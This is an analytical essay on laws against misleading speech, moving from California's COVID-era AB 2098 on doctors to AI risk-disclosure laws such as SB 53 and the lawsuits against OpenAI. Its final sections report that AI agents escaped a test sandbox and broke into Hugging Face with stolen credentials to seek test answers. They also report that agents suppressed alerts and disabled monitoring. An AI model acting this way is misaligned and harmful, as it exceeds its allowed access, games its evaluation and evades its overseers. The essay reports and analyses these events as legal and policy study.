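The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2098* defined misinformation as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". The standard of care is the skill, knowledge and care that doctors reasonably use in similar circumstances, and courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish it. Disinformation meant misinformation that a doctor spread deliberately, with malice or an intent to mislead. The definition of misinformation did not require a doctor to know that the information was false, so a doctor who honestly believed what she told a patient could still break the law.

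The law applied only to doctors licensed by the state's two medical boards, and only when they gave information to a patient under their care in the form of treatment or advice. Governor Gavin Newsom stressed that it did not cover discussions on social media, ENTtoday reported. A board that found a violation could discipline the doctor and, in a serious case, revoke their licence.

The legislature cited more than 6 million deaths worldwide, nearly 90,000 of them in California, and CDC data showing that unvaccinated people were 11 times more likely to die of COVID-19. It found that misinformation had weakened confidence in the vaccines and put lives at serious risk. It also cited news reports that licensed health professionals were among the most dangerous sources of misinformation. But professionals who reach a large audience presumably do so through broadcasts and posts, which the law did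 not cover.

An earlier draft set a higher threshold for discipline. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* shows that false information would have had to contradict the consensus so badly that spreading it amounted to gross negligence, which California courts define as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. The Medical Board of California asked lawmakers to replace that test with "contrary to the standard of care". It also wanted to remove any doubt about whether it had to prove harm to a patient. Lawmakers adopted the new wording. Existing law already covered gross negligence and repeated negligent acts, so the change apparently let a board act on a single act of ordinary negligence if it concerned COVID-19. It also left the phrases about consensus and the standard of care side by side with nothing to connect them.

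### Two judges and one definition

Mark McDonald, a psychiatrist, and Jeff Barke, a physician, sued before the law took effect. Both had publicly opposed mask requirements and the early use of vaccines instead of drugs such as ivermectin. Judge Fred Slaughter of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block the law on 28 December 2022 in *Mark McDonald et al. v. Kristina D. Lawson et al*.

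Slaughter read the definition as three separate requirements. A board would have to prove that the information was demonstrably false, that it contradicted an existing scientific consensus, and that a competent colleague would not have given it to a patient in similar circumstances. The state's lawyers conceded that a doctor was not liable if the consensus was unclear, because there was nothing to contradict. Slaughter concluded that the familiar standard of care, together with the other limits, made the law clear enough.

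He also rejected the doctors' free speech claim, reasoning that the law regulated treatment and affected speech only incidentally. Doctors could still discuss the pros and cons of a treatment, recommend it and give their opinion, as long as they did not present false information as settled fact.

On 25 January 2023, Judge William Shubb blocked the law in *Høeg v. Newsom* and a companion case. The plaintiffs included doctors who had told patients about possible risks of the vaccines and about flaws in the research supporting vaccines and universal masking. Shubb found in his *Memorandum and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2023) that "contemporary scientific consensus" had no established meaning in medicine. The law left unclear who decided whether a consensus existed, and whether it had to exist among practising doctors, researchers, professional bodies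 or health officials. It also left unclear whether the agreement had to be Californian or worldwide, how large a majority it took, how recent it had to be and where a doctor should look it up. Anyone writing a consensus test, including one for forecasts about AI, has to answer these questions.

Judges had not defined scientific consensus consistently. Judge Shubb listed rulings that found one in CDC guidance, in the policies of California's health department, in the approval of a drug, and in the standards of an international professional body. One appeals court had defined a medical consensus as the absence of significant disagreement among doctors, a much stricter test than relying on one agency's statement. The state offered no evidence that "scientific consensus" had a technical meaning, and its lawyer declined at the hearing to say what specific conduct the law might prohibit.

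The state argued that some facts are plainly settled, such as that apples contain sugar and that a virus causes measles. Shubb replied that the law concerned a disease scientists had studied for only a few years, and that their conclusions about it had kept changing.

He did not think the rest of the definition helped. He called it "grammatically incoherent" and noted that the standard of care applies to care, not to information. He thought the text could just as plausibly mean that a doctor who contradicted the consensus automatically breached the standard of care. He also doubted that requiring the information to be false was a separate safeguard, since a board that considered a matter settled by consensus was unlikely to call the dissenting view true.

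Slaughter's reading fits the drafting history better, since the Medical Board evidently expected to have to prove a breach of the standard of care. On that reading, a doctor who met the standard was safe from discipline under the law even if she misjudged the consensus. But she had to decide what to tell her patient before she knew which reading her board would adopt. Slaughter also left most of Shubb's questions unanswered, because he said little about how to identify a consensus and relied on the other requirements to limit the law.

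Shubb's injunction protected only the plaintiffs, the people they represented and the members of the organisations that had sued. One of those organisations was the California chapter of Children's Health Defense, the group that had copied the BMJ's article. The law still applied to other California doctors, who could risk their licences by giving advice that protected doctors could give without that risk. A third federal judge paused a parallel case (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, *Order Staying Case*, 2022). Newsom did not appeal Shubb's injunction but waited for the appeal court to rule on the other two decisions, according to KFF Health News' *California's Covid Misinformation Law Is Entangled in Lawsuits, Conflicting Rulings*.

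### One sentence at three dates

The dispute over airborne spread shows how the definition would have worked if it had been in force throughout the pandemic. Suppose a doctor had told a patient, "The virus is airborne, so keeping your distance indoors is not enough."

| Question for the board | 1 April 2020 | November 2020 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a consensus? | Yes, if the WHO's position counts: the virus is not airborne | Doubtful: the WHO calls airborne spread possible but unlikely, and 239 scientists have publicly disagreed | Yes: the WHO and the CDC accept airborne spread |
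| Does the sentence contradict it? | Yes | Only if the WHO's position is enough | No |
| Is the sentence false? | A board would probably think so | Undecided | No |
| Does it breach the standard of care? | Arguable | Probably not | No |
| Result | Misinformation, unless the standard of care protects the doctor | Depends on whose agreement counts | Allowed |

The virus spread in the same way on all three dates. In April 2020 the doctor's best defence would have been that her advice met the standard of care. Most colleagues were recommending distance and handwashing, but she added a precaution without removing any of theirs, so an expert witness might well have called her advice reasonable. She would have lost that defence if contradicting the consensus was itself a breach, as Shubb thought the text might mean.

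By November 2020, the outcome would have depended on how the board interpreted "consensus," which the law did not define. The state conceded that doctors were safe where the consensus was unclear, but this would have protected a doctor only if the board agreed that it was unclear. A board that equated consensus with the WHO's position could still have charged her.

The timing of the hearing also mattered, because the definition tied the "contemporary" consensus to the time of the conversation but set no date for judging whether a statement was "false". A doctor charged in April 2020 whose hearing took place in 2022 could have argued that her statement had been true all along, which would have been a complete defence on Slaughter's reading. A wrongful penalty was therefore most likely if the board acted quickly, while the evidence was still poor.

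The opposite claim, "The virus is not airborne", was the WHO's position in April 2020. By December 2021 it was false and contradicted the consensus, and a doctor who had missed the agencies' quiet changes of position could have faced discipline for repeating it without any intent to mislead. The law had no explicit good-faith exception, so she too would have had to argue that a competent colleague might have made the same mistake.

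### The case for disciplining bad advice

Patients rely on their doctors because they usually can't judge medical evidence themselves, and nobody else is in the consulting room to correct a mistake. California has allowed its regulators to punish unprofessional conduct since 1876. In 1936 a court upheld sanctions against a doctor who had made false claims about his ability to treat hernias. Slaughter quoted an earlier ruling that a doctor may not tell a patient to "rely on quack medicine".

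A defence of the law in Physician's Weekly also cited the standards of care doctors already work under. According to Cordura, the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, co-sponsored the bill. The First Amendment Coalition's *California law on Covid falsehoods put on hold* reported that Newsom said the law was for egregious cases in which a doctor acted with malice or strayed from established standards.

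A doctor who told a high-risk patient in 2022 to take ivermectin instead of a vaccine was endangering the patient by recommending a drug that had failed in a large trial. But that danger is a better argument for judging doctors by the standard of care than by a consensus test. If the standard of care already covers bad advice, a separate law for COVID-19 adds little. A legislative report on the bill acknowledged that the boards might already have had the power they needed. The bill would make that power clear and discourage doctors from sharing information that undermined public health efforts. The second purpose is harder to defend, because a doctor can undermine those efforts by telling a patient something true.

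The standard of care also works better when evidence is uncertain. Suppose the doctor in April 2020 had told her patient that the WHO disagreed with her and the evidence was thin, but that opening a window was easy. She would still have contradicted the agency, but a competent colleague would probably not have found her advice careless. The standard favours the majority, since expert witnesses describe what other doctors do. But unlike a bare consensus test, it leaves room to consider the doctor's reasons, her caution and the patient's circumstances.

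### The boards' powers after the repeal

The repeal followed a hearing at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the state's lawyer had trouble defending the law, according to Reason's *California Quietly Repeals Restrictions on Doctors' COVID-19 Advice*. In February 2024 the Ninth Circuit set aside Slaughter's order because the repeal had made the case moot (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Mark McDonald et al. v. Kristina D. Lawson et al*, 2024). Shubb then dismissed his two cases.

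By then Pierre Kory, a doctor known for promoting ivermectin, and two colleagues had filed another suit, in January 2024, challenging the boards' general power to discipline doctors for departing from the standard of care. In April, Shubb refused to block that power. According to their lawyer's summary in Jaffe (2024), *Judge Shubb Denies the Preliminary Injunction in Kory v. Bonta*, Shubb reasoned that a board may regulate anything a doctor tells a patient about medical care because such speech is incidental to treatment.

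The Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal that November in *Kory v. Bonta* (2024), holding that the general power regulates conduct, not speech, and that the doctors faced no credible threat of prosecution. The record contained only one disciplinary case over COVID-19 treatment or communication, against a doctor who had encouraged a patient to take veterinary ivermectin and who surrendered her licence. If that record is complete, the boards used AB 2098 against one doctor at most. The law's main effect was probably on what other doctors felt able to say, which nobody has measured.

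The US Supreme Court declined to hear Kory's case on 20 April 2026. Three weeks earlier it had decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, a challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy (counselling that tries to change a patient's sexual orientation or gender identity). According to *The Supreme Court Denied Cert in Kory v. Bonta* (Jaffe, 2026), the Court held 8–1 that speech that is itself a treatment has full free speech protection. Slaughter and the Ninth Circuit had both relied on earlier rulings that upheld conversion therapy bans, so the decision weakened the legal basis of their orders.

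Kory's side then asked Shubb again for a preliminary injunction, and this time he granted it. Grimes (2026) reported the ruling on 7 August in the California Globe, a conservative news site, relying mainly on the plaintiffs. The injunction bars the boards from investigating or disciplining the three doctors over the viewpoint of their COVID-19 advice, even when it departs from public health authorities' position. Kory said the judge had also ruled that a board could not present a case about a doctor's viewpoint as a breach of the standard of care. The injunction protects only the three doctors and lasts until Shubb makes a final decision.

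## Laws against misleading statements about AI catastrophic risk

Three years after it passed AB 2098 for doctors, the California Legislature wrote an accuracy rule for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The rule covers only what a company says about the dangers of its own models, and its ban does not refer to scientific consensus. New York has since adopted almost the same wording, and a bill in Congress would override both states' rules with a narrower one.

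### California's ban

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks their own models pose or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they may not mislead people about whether they are following it. These bans do not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

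A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million the year before. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

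Much of what people say about the dangers of AI therefore falls outside the ban. Job losses, biased decisions and dangerous information that anyone can find in a library are not catastrophic risks in this sense. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough computing power, so a forecast about models that nobody has trained yet may also fall outside the ban, although a prosecutor could argue that it concerns the company's management of risk.

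The legislature did not name a benchmark for deciding what is false, but the records the law requires companies to keep are an obvious one. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new model. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years. If it publicly claimed that a model was harmless, the attorney general could compare the claim with what its own testers had written.

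Despite the good-faith exception, a company that sincerely believed a false claim but had been careless in checking it could still face a penalty. The legislature did not specify whether the company must prove its good faith or the state must disprove it.

The word "reasonable" could bring back a consensus test, because a court deciding whether an unusual claim about AI risk was reasonable may well ask whether other experts would have made it. A company would pass easily if its view was close to the majority's, and would otherwise have to convince a judge that its reasons were good.

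### The late amendments

The ban covers all frontier developers, but only large ones face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company with a qualifying model and $400 million in revenue would break the law by lying about the model's risks, but would owe no penalty under SB 53. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Lawmakers added the good-faith exception and the $1 million cap after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had first passed the bill by 10 votes to 0. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists both among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The earlier version had no exemption for honest and reasonable mistakes, and its maximum penalty was $10 million.

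The exception made the ban safer for honest companies, but other amendments from the same period made it harder for outsiders to discover false statements. Lawmakers dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030 and removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. They also replaced a requirement that developers publish assessments of the models they use internally with one to send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office.

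The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected that the bill could impose a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but lawmakers did not add this. A correction period would have been sensible for an honest mistake in a published report, since readers mainly need the correction, but it would also have let a company mislead people without penalty until someone noticed.

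The committee's case for forcing companies to disclose what they know relied on a comparison with tobacco companies, which denied that smoking caused cancer when the best evidence that it did was in their own files. The expert group that Newsom had convened on AI policy pointed out that cigarette makers had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and that AI companies similarly have the fullest information about their own models.

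### New York, Congress and Europe

New York passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York State Legislature's amended *RAISE Act* lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million and copied California's ban on misleading statements, along with its exception, almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

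Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its main accuracy rule, in section 4(e), covers only the transparency report that a developer must publish when it releases a model.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Federal bill, section 4(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the statement appears | Anywhere | Anywhere | Only in the transparency report |
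| Subject | The company's own catastrophic risks and how it manages them | The same | Anything the report must cover |
| Must the company have known? | No | No | Yes |
| Exception | Good faith and reasonable | The same | The same |
| Who can face a penalty | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |
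| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general, and state ones who opt in |

Section 4(e) would forbid a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" a required topic. The words "false impression" would cover a report that misleads readers with true sentences. The good-faith exception adds little, because the ban already requires knowledge, and a developer is rarely acting in good faith when it says something it knows to be false. The exception might protect a deliberate simplification, or a vague phrase chosen to keep a dangerous detail secret.

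The bill also leaves out the word "materially", and the required topics include a model's release date and the languages it supports. A company would therefore violate section 4(e) by knowingly listing the wrong languages in its report, but an executive could knowingly lie in an interview about the model's usefulness to bioterrorists without violating it. This is an odd result for a bill about catastrophic risk, and it comes from tying the rule to one document. But tying the rule to one document also lets a company know exactly which sentences could bring a penalty and check them before publication.

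Another part of the bill is stricter. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to hire a licensed outside assessor and report to the government on the findings. It could face a penalty for a material misrepresentation or omission in that report, and the clause doesn't require that the company knew about it.

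If Congress passed the bill, it would probably override the state bans. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency obligations on AI developers over catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. General laws, including those against fraud, would still apply. But no rule specific to AI risk would then cover what companies say in interviews, advertisements or blog posts.

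Congress does not seem close to passing the bill. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterm elections as essentially gone. The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the full House had not voted on any of the AI bills its committees had approved. By late November, Trahan and the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had released a revised outline (Faisal, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, 2026), so the wording of section 4(e) may change.

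The European Union's AI Act concentrates on what companies tell regulators. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to an official request. This maximum is far higher than the American ones. The clause does not cover statements to the public, so it does not discourage companies from giving interviews.

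### Who can speak freely

The three American texts impose duties only on developers, so they do not apply to academics, campaigners, journalists or members of the public. A professor who announced that a company's model would kill millions, or that it was perfectly safe, would face no penalty under them, however wrong the claim was. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities for academic research on AI, which protects a university that trains a very large model itself.

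The state bans are also limited to a developer's statements about risk from "its" frontier models, so they wouldn't apply to a company that exaggerated the dangers of a rival's model. They also wouldn't apply to a trade association or an investor who assured the public that a company's models were safe, unless a court treated the assurance as the company's own.

These limits prevent the most obvious repeat of the pandemic errors. Li Wenliang and Matthew Knight were individuals who contradicted an authority, and a person in their position today could contradict every AI company without breaking these laws. The remaining danger is that the companies themselves will say less. They are among the few organisations that can test the newest models before release, so an early warning about one of those models may have to come from them.

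### The incentive to stay silent

Shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, readers argued about whether it would discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk in the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. One commenter objected that a court might find any statement "materially false or misleading," so companies now had a reason to avoid the subject altogether. Another replied that the good-faith exception would make a case hard to prove.

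The first commenter answered that silence in interviews and posts was probably safer still. A company may have to go to court to benefit from even a generous exception, but it can't be sued over an interview it didn't give. The commenter added that the effect would be worst when a company's representative wanted to say something far from prevailing opinion, and gave COVID-19 as a comparison. This is because a company that repeats what most experts believe can easily show that its statement was reasonable, so the incentive to stay quiet is strongest for people whose warnings would tell the public something new.

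Another participant, tlevin, agreed that the ban would be a problem on its own. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, so they cannot avoid the subject. tlevin argued that penalising false statements made in bad faith does more good than harm as long as companies have to say something reasonably detailed. The commenter conceded that this might be true of the law as a whole, but maintained that the incentive still applied to podcasts and blog posts, where companies are not required to say anything.

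Both have a point, but about different kinds of statement. Required reports are a good answer for test results on a finished model, but a poor one for a researcher's hunch about the next model or an executive's private estimate, which no company has to publish. The reports also come late, since a large developer doesn't have to publish its assessment of a model until the day of release. Before then, it only has to give the state a confidential summary, and only if it is already using the model internally. Tlevin's argument would have been stronger before the late amendments, when the public would have seen those internal assessments too.

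The strength of the incentive is harder to judge. For the smallest company that can face a penalty, with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Few companies would change what they say to avoid that. An investigation probably matters more, because it might bring embarrassing internal documents into court. Companies gain little from discussing catastrophes that their own products might cause, so even a modest deterrent could persuade a cautious legal department to cancel an interview. As another participant in the thread remarked, companies had reasons to avoid the subject before SB 53. Those reasons make the law's additional effect hard to isolate.

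Not all the speech lost to the ban is valuable. A company tempted to exaggerate its safety may say nothing instead, as the legislature intended. The ban is harmful only to the extent that it discourages honest and useful statements. Companies have more to gain from reassuring people than from alarming them, so false reassurance is probably the more common temptation, which makes the ban worth having. Honest warnings are rarer, but losing one could matter much more than losing an advertisement.

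A company can also respond to the ban by using vague language that is almost impossible to prove false, such as calling a risk "under active review" or a safeguard "robust". SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each part of managing risk but sets no standard for how much detail is enough. New York's version is better because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the same topics.

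### Five statements under the three texts

Suppose that each of these statements comes from a large frontier developer operating in both states, or from someone who works there.

| Statement | California and New York | Federal bill, section 4(e) |
|---|---|---|
| An executive tells an interviewer that there is a 25 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe | Probably outside the ban if it is about AI in general. If it is about the company's own models, the exception protects an honest and reasonable estimate | Outside |
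| A company web page claims that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon | Covered, and a likely violation if the company's tests had shown otherwise | Outside, unless the report repeats the claim and the company knows it is wrong |
| An employee posts that the risk is higher than in the company's official report | Outside, if the employee is speaking personally | Outside |
| A system card describes the catastrophic risk as very low | Covered, and a possible violation if the company was careless | Covered, but a violation only if the company knew better |
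| The company declines to comment | Outside, but the required reports are still due | Outside, but the required reports are still due |

The executive's estimate is the hardest to call false. If no catastrophe happens, that won't refute it, because she gave that outcome a 75 per cent chance. Courts also tend to allow more leeway for opinions and forecasts than for statements of fact. The clearest violation would be an estimate about the company's own models that she did not believe. If she had told her board 25 per cent and the public 2 per cent, the board minutes would show her bad faith.

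An honest estimate of 25 per cent is legally riskier for a speaker if most experts say 1 per cent, since the state could argue that her estimate was unreasonable. She would improve her position by explaining her reasons and acknowledging that most colleagues disagree. A careful doctor could have done roughly the same in April 2020 when telling a patient that the coronavirus was airborne. This works well in an essay, but she may not get the chance in a short television interview, and her company's lawyers may prefer that she avoid the subject.

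The claim about biological weapons is much easier to check. Suppose the company had asked people without training in biology to plan an attack, half of them with the model's help, and those with help had done clearly better. The web page would then be false on the subject that the law covers. If the two groups had done equally well, one experiment still would not justify "cannot", though "our tests found no sign that it helps" would be accurate. A court could accept the stronger wording as a reasonable summary or find it misleading. The federal bill would not cover the web page whatever the result, even if the company had known that the claim was false.

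The employee's post could be the closest equivalent to an early warning from inside an institution. The laws bind the developer, so an employee who speaks only for himself breaks none of them, even if he is wrong. But SB 53's whistleblower provisions give him little protection for a public post, because they mainly cover reports to officials and to managers with authority over the problem. If he wrote that testers had found something the official report left out, the attorney general would have a reason to ask the company for the test results.

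A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It can serve as the transparency report, which the company is required to publish. If testers had judged the risk high and managers had changed the wording to "very low", the card would violate all three texts. If the testers had run out of time and nobody had checked whether the tests were adequate, the state laws could still penalise the company for an unreasonable claim. The company would probably not be liable under the federal bill, since it did not know that the statement was wrong.

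A careful card might also prove mistaken, for instance if users found a way around the safeguards six months later. The state exception depends on the circumstances in which the company made the statement, so the later discovery would not turn a reasonable assessment into a violation. AB 2098, by contrast, did not specify whether a board should judge the falsity of a doctor's statement by the evidence at the time or at the hearing. The law is less clear if the company learns of the problem and leaves the old card on its website. SB 53 does not expressly require companies to correct earlier statements, so a court would have to decide whether leaving the card up amounted to making the statement again.

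Declining to comment is lawful everywhere, because a refusal to answer is not a statement. But in California, a large developer that leaves out the required summary of its risk assessments could owe a penalty of up to $1 million. Smaller frontier developers there don't have to publish this summary. Their transparency reports need only include basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, so they can legally say nothing about catastrophic risk.

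## The first accusations against OpenAI

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, but he based the case on older laws.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In its published safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

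The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that this rating triggered safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. These safeguards were meant to protect against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can write whatever safety plan it likes, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

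OpenAI had anticipated the complaint in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous. The framework could be read as requiring these safeguards for High cyber capability alone whenever OpenAI used a model internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and it told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

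Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary on the 2025 version, lists safeguards against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) among the consequences of High cyber capability, but qualifies this with "probably". The Midas Project's reading was therefore the natural one, though not the only possible one.

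OpenAI's claim about autonomy was weaker than its claim about the wording. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It also treated missing evidence inconsistently. It had no definitive proof that the model was High in cybersecurity, but gave it that rating because it could not rule the possibility out. Yet when it had no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy, it proceeded as if the model did not. OpenAI also wrote in the card that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". An improvement need not amount to the full ability, but it was a reason to be equally cautious about both.

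It is hard to call any of this a misleading statement, because OpenAI disclosed its interpretation, its lack of tests and a weakness in its monitoring on the day of release. It monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this was not good enough for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. The stronger accusation is that OpenAI didn't follow its framework. A company's own documents are a useful benchmark because the company can't complain that someone else chose them, but they constrain it much less if it can decide what they mean on the day they first apply.

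The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any action on the allegation since. In July, after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, Fortune (2026) reported that experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one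 with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it closely monitored its models during development and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent them from breaking out and doing damage. The state alleges that OpenAI instead ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had left the test environment. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it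 about the attack, days later.

A court can compare both assurances with OpenAI's logs, alerts and engineers' messages. The state has already made one such comparison. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. OpenAI would have misled the public if it had implied that the 27 were the full total. If it had presented them as examples, or had counted only the more serious incidents, it would have been secretive but not deceptive.

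OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour. OpenAI took these steps after the attack, so they don't answer the allegation that its earlier assurances were false. Similar problems at other companies don't answer it either. The state also disputes that OpenAI has been open, alleging that the company answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

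### Why the state used older laws

The state sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The complaint's caption and opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53, and neither do the reports of the suit by Xinhua, Boone or Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, and a violation of another statute can count as unlawful. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework, but it does not present the allegation that way in those paragraphs.

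The older Unfair Competition Law is easier to use against these assurances than SB 53. Under SB 53, the state would have to link the assurances to catastrophic risk, although the agents reached only five customer datasets, and overcome the exception for honest and reasonable statements. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold or exception. Under it, a business practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone.

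The penalties look smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant compared with up to $1 million under SB 53, but the total would depend on how the court counted violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and is seeking a court order to change them.

The good-faith exception therefore protects companies less than SB 53 alone suggests. A company that made an honest mistake in describing its safeguards could be safe under SB 53 and still be sued under the general law. In principle, the same could happen with an honest warning that proves wrong, if a court regards the warning as a business practice. The federal bill would not remove this risk, since it would leave general laws in force.

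SB 53's other provisions didn't cover the attack well either. KQED reports that developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to add requirements for monitoring and security during development, though the company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier.

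### When a warning becomes evidence

The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", citing in part OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. Those warnings make it hard for the company to claim that the attack took it by surprise, and they make the alleged gap between its words and its conduct look worse. OpenAI's knowledge of the danger probably matters most to the nuisance claim, since the state can prove a deceptive practice without it.

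Bonta has used more recent disclosures in the same way. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A safety law should encourage companies to publish this kind of information, but in this case it was cited in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

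A cautious lawyer could conclude from this that a company is legally safer if it never mentions a danger, because years of public discussion create a record of what it knew that the state can use against it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports the same conclusion. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution, which exposed it to the Midas Project's complaint that it had ignored the consequences of its own rating. It could not have faced that accusation if it had waited for definitive proof before rating the model High.

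Bonta says the liability comes from the missing safeguards. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, a Wall Street Journal report (Wells, 2026), quotes him as saying, "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." On this view, a warning does not hurt a company legally if the company acts on it, and may even help by showing that the company took care. The warnings hurt OpenAI here only because, according to the state, it understood the risk and ran the tests anyway.

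Staying silent would not have protected OpenAI much either. Its own tests showed how well its models could hack, and the state could have demanded the results. GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity evaluations, so if OpenAI had given it a lower rating, it would have had to explain why it disregarded those results. A company that knew of a danger and told nobody would also look worse in court than one that had spoken up.

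The answer is good but incomplete, because no company can be certain that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's sandbox failed because of a flaw nobody knew about, and a court judges a safeguard after it has failed. A company that is unsure about its defences has some reason to keep its doubts to itself, even if it intends to act on them. As with SB 53's ban, the effect should be strongest for early hunches and private worries, which no company has to publish.

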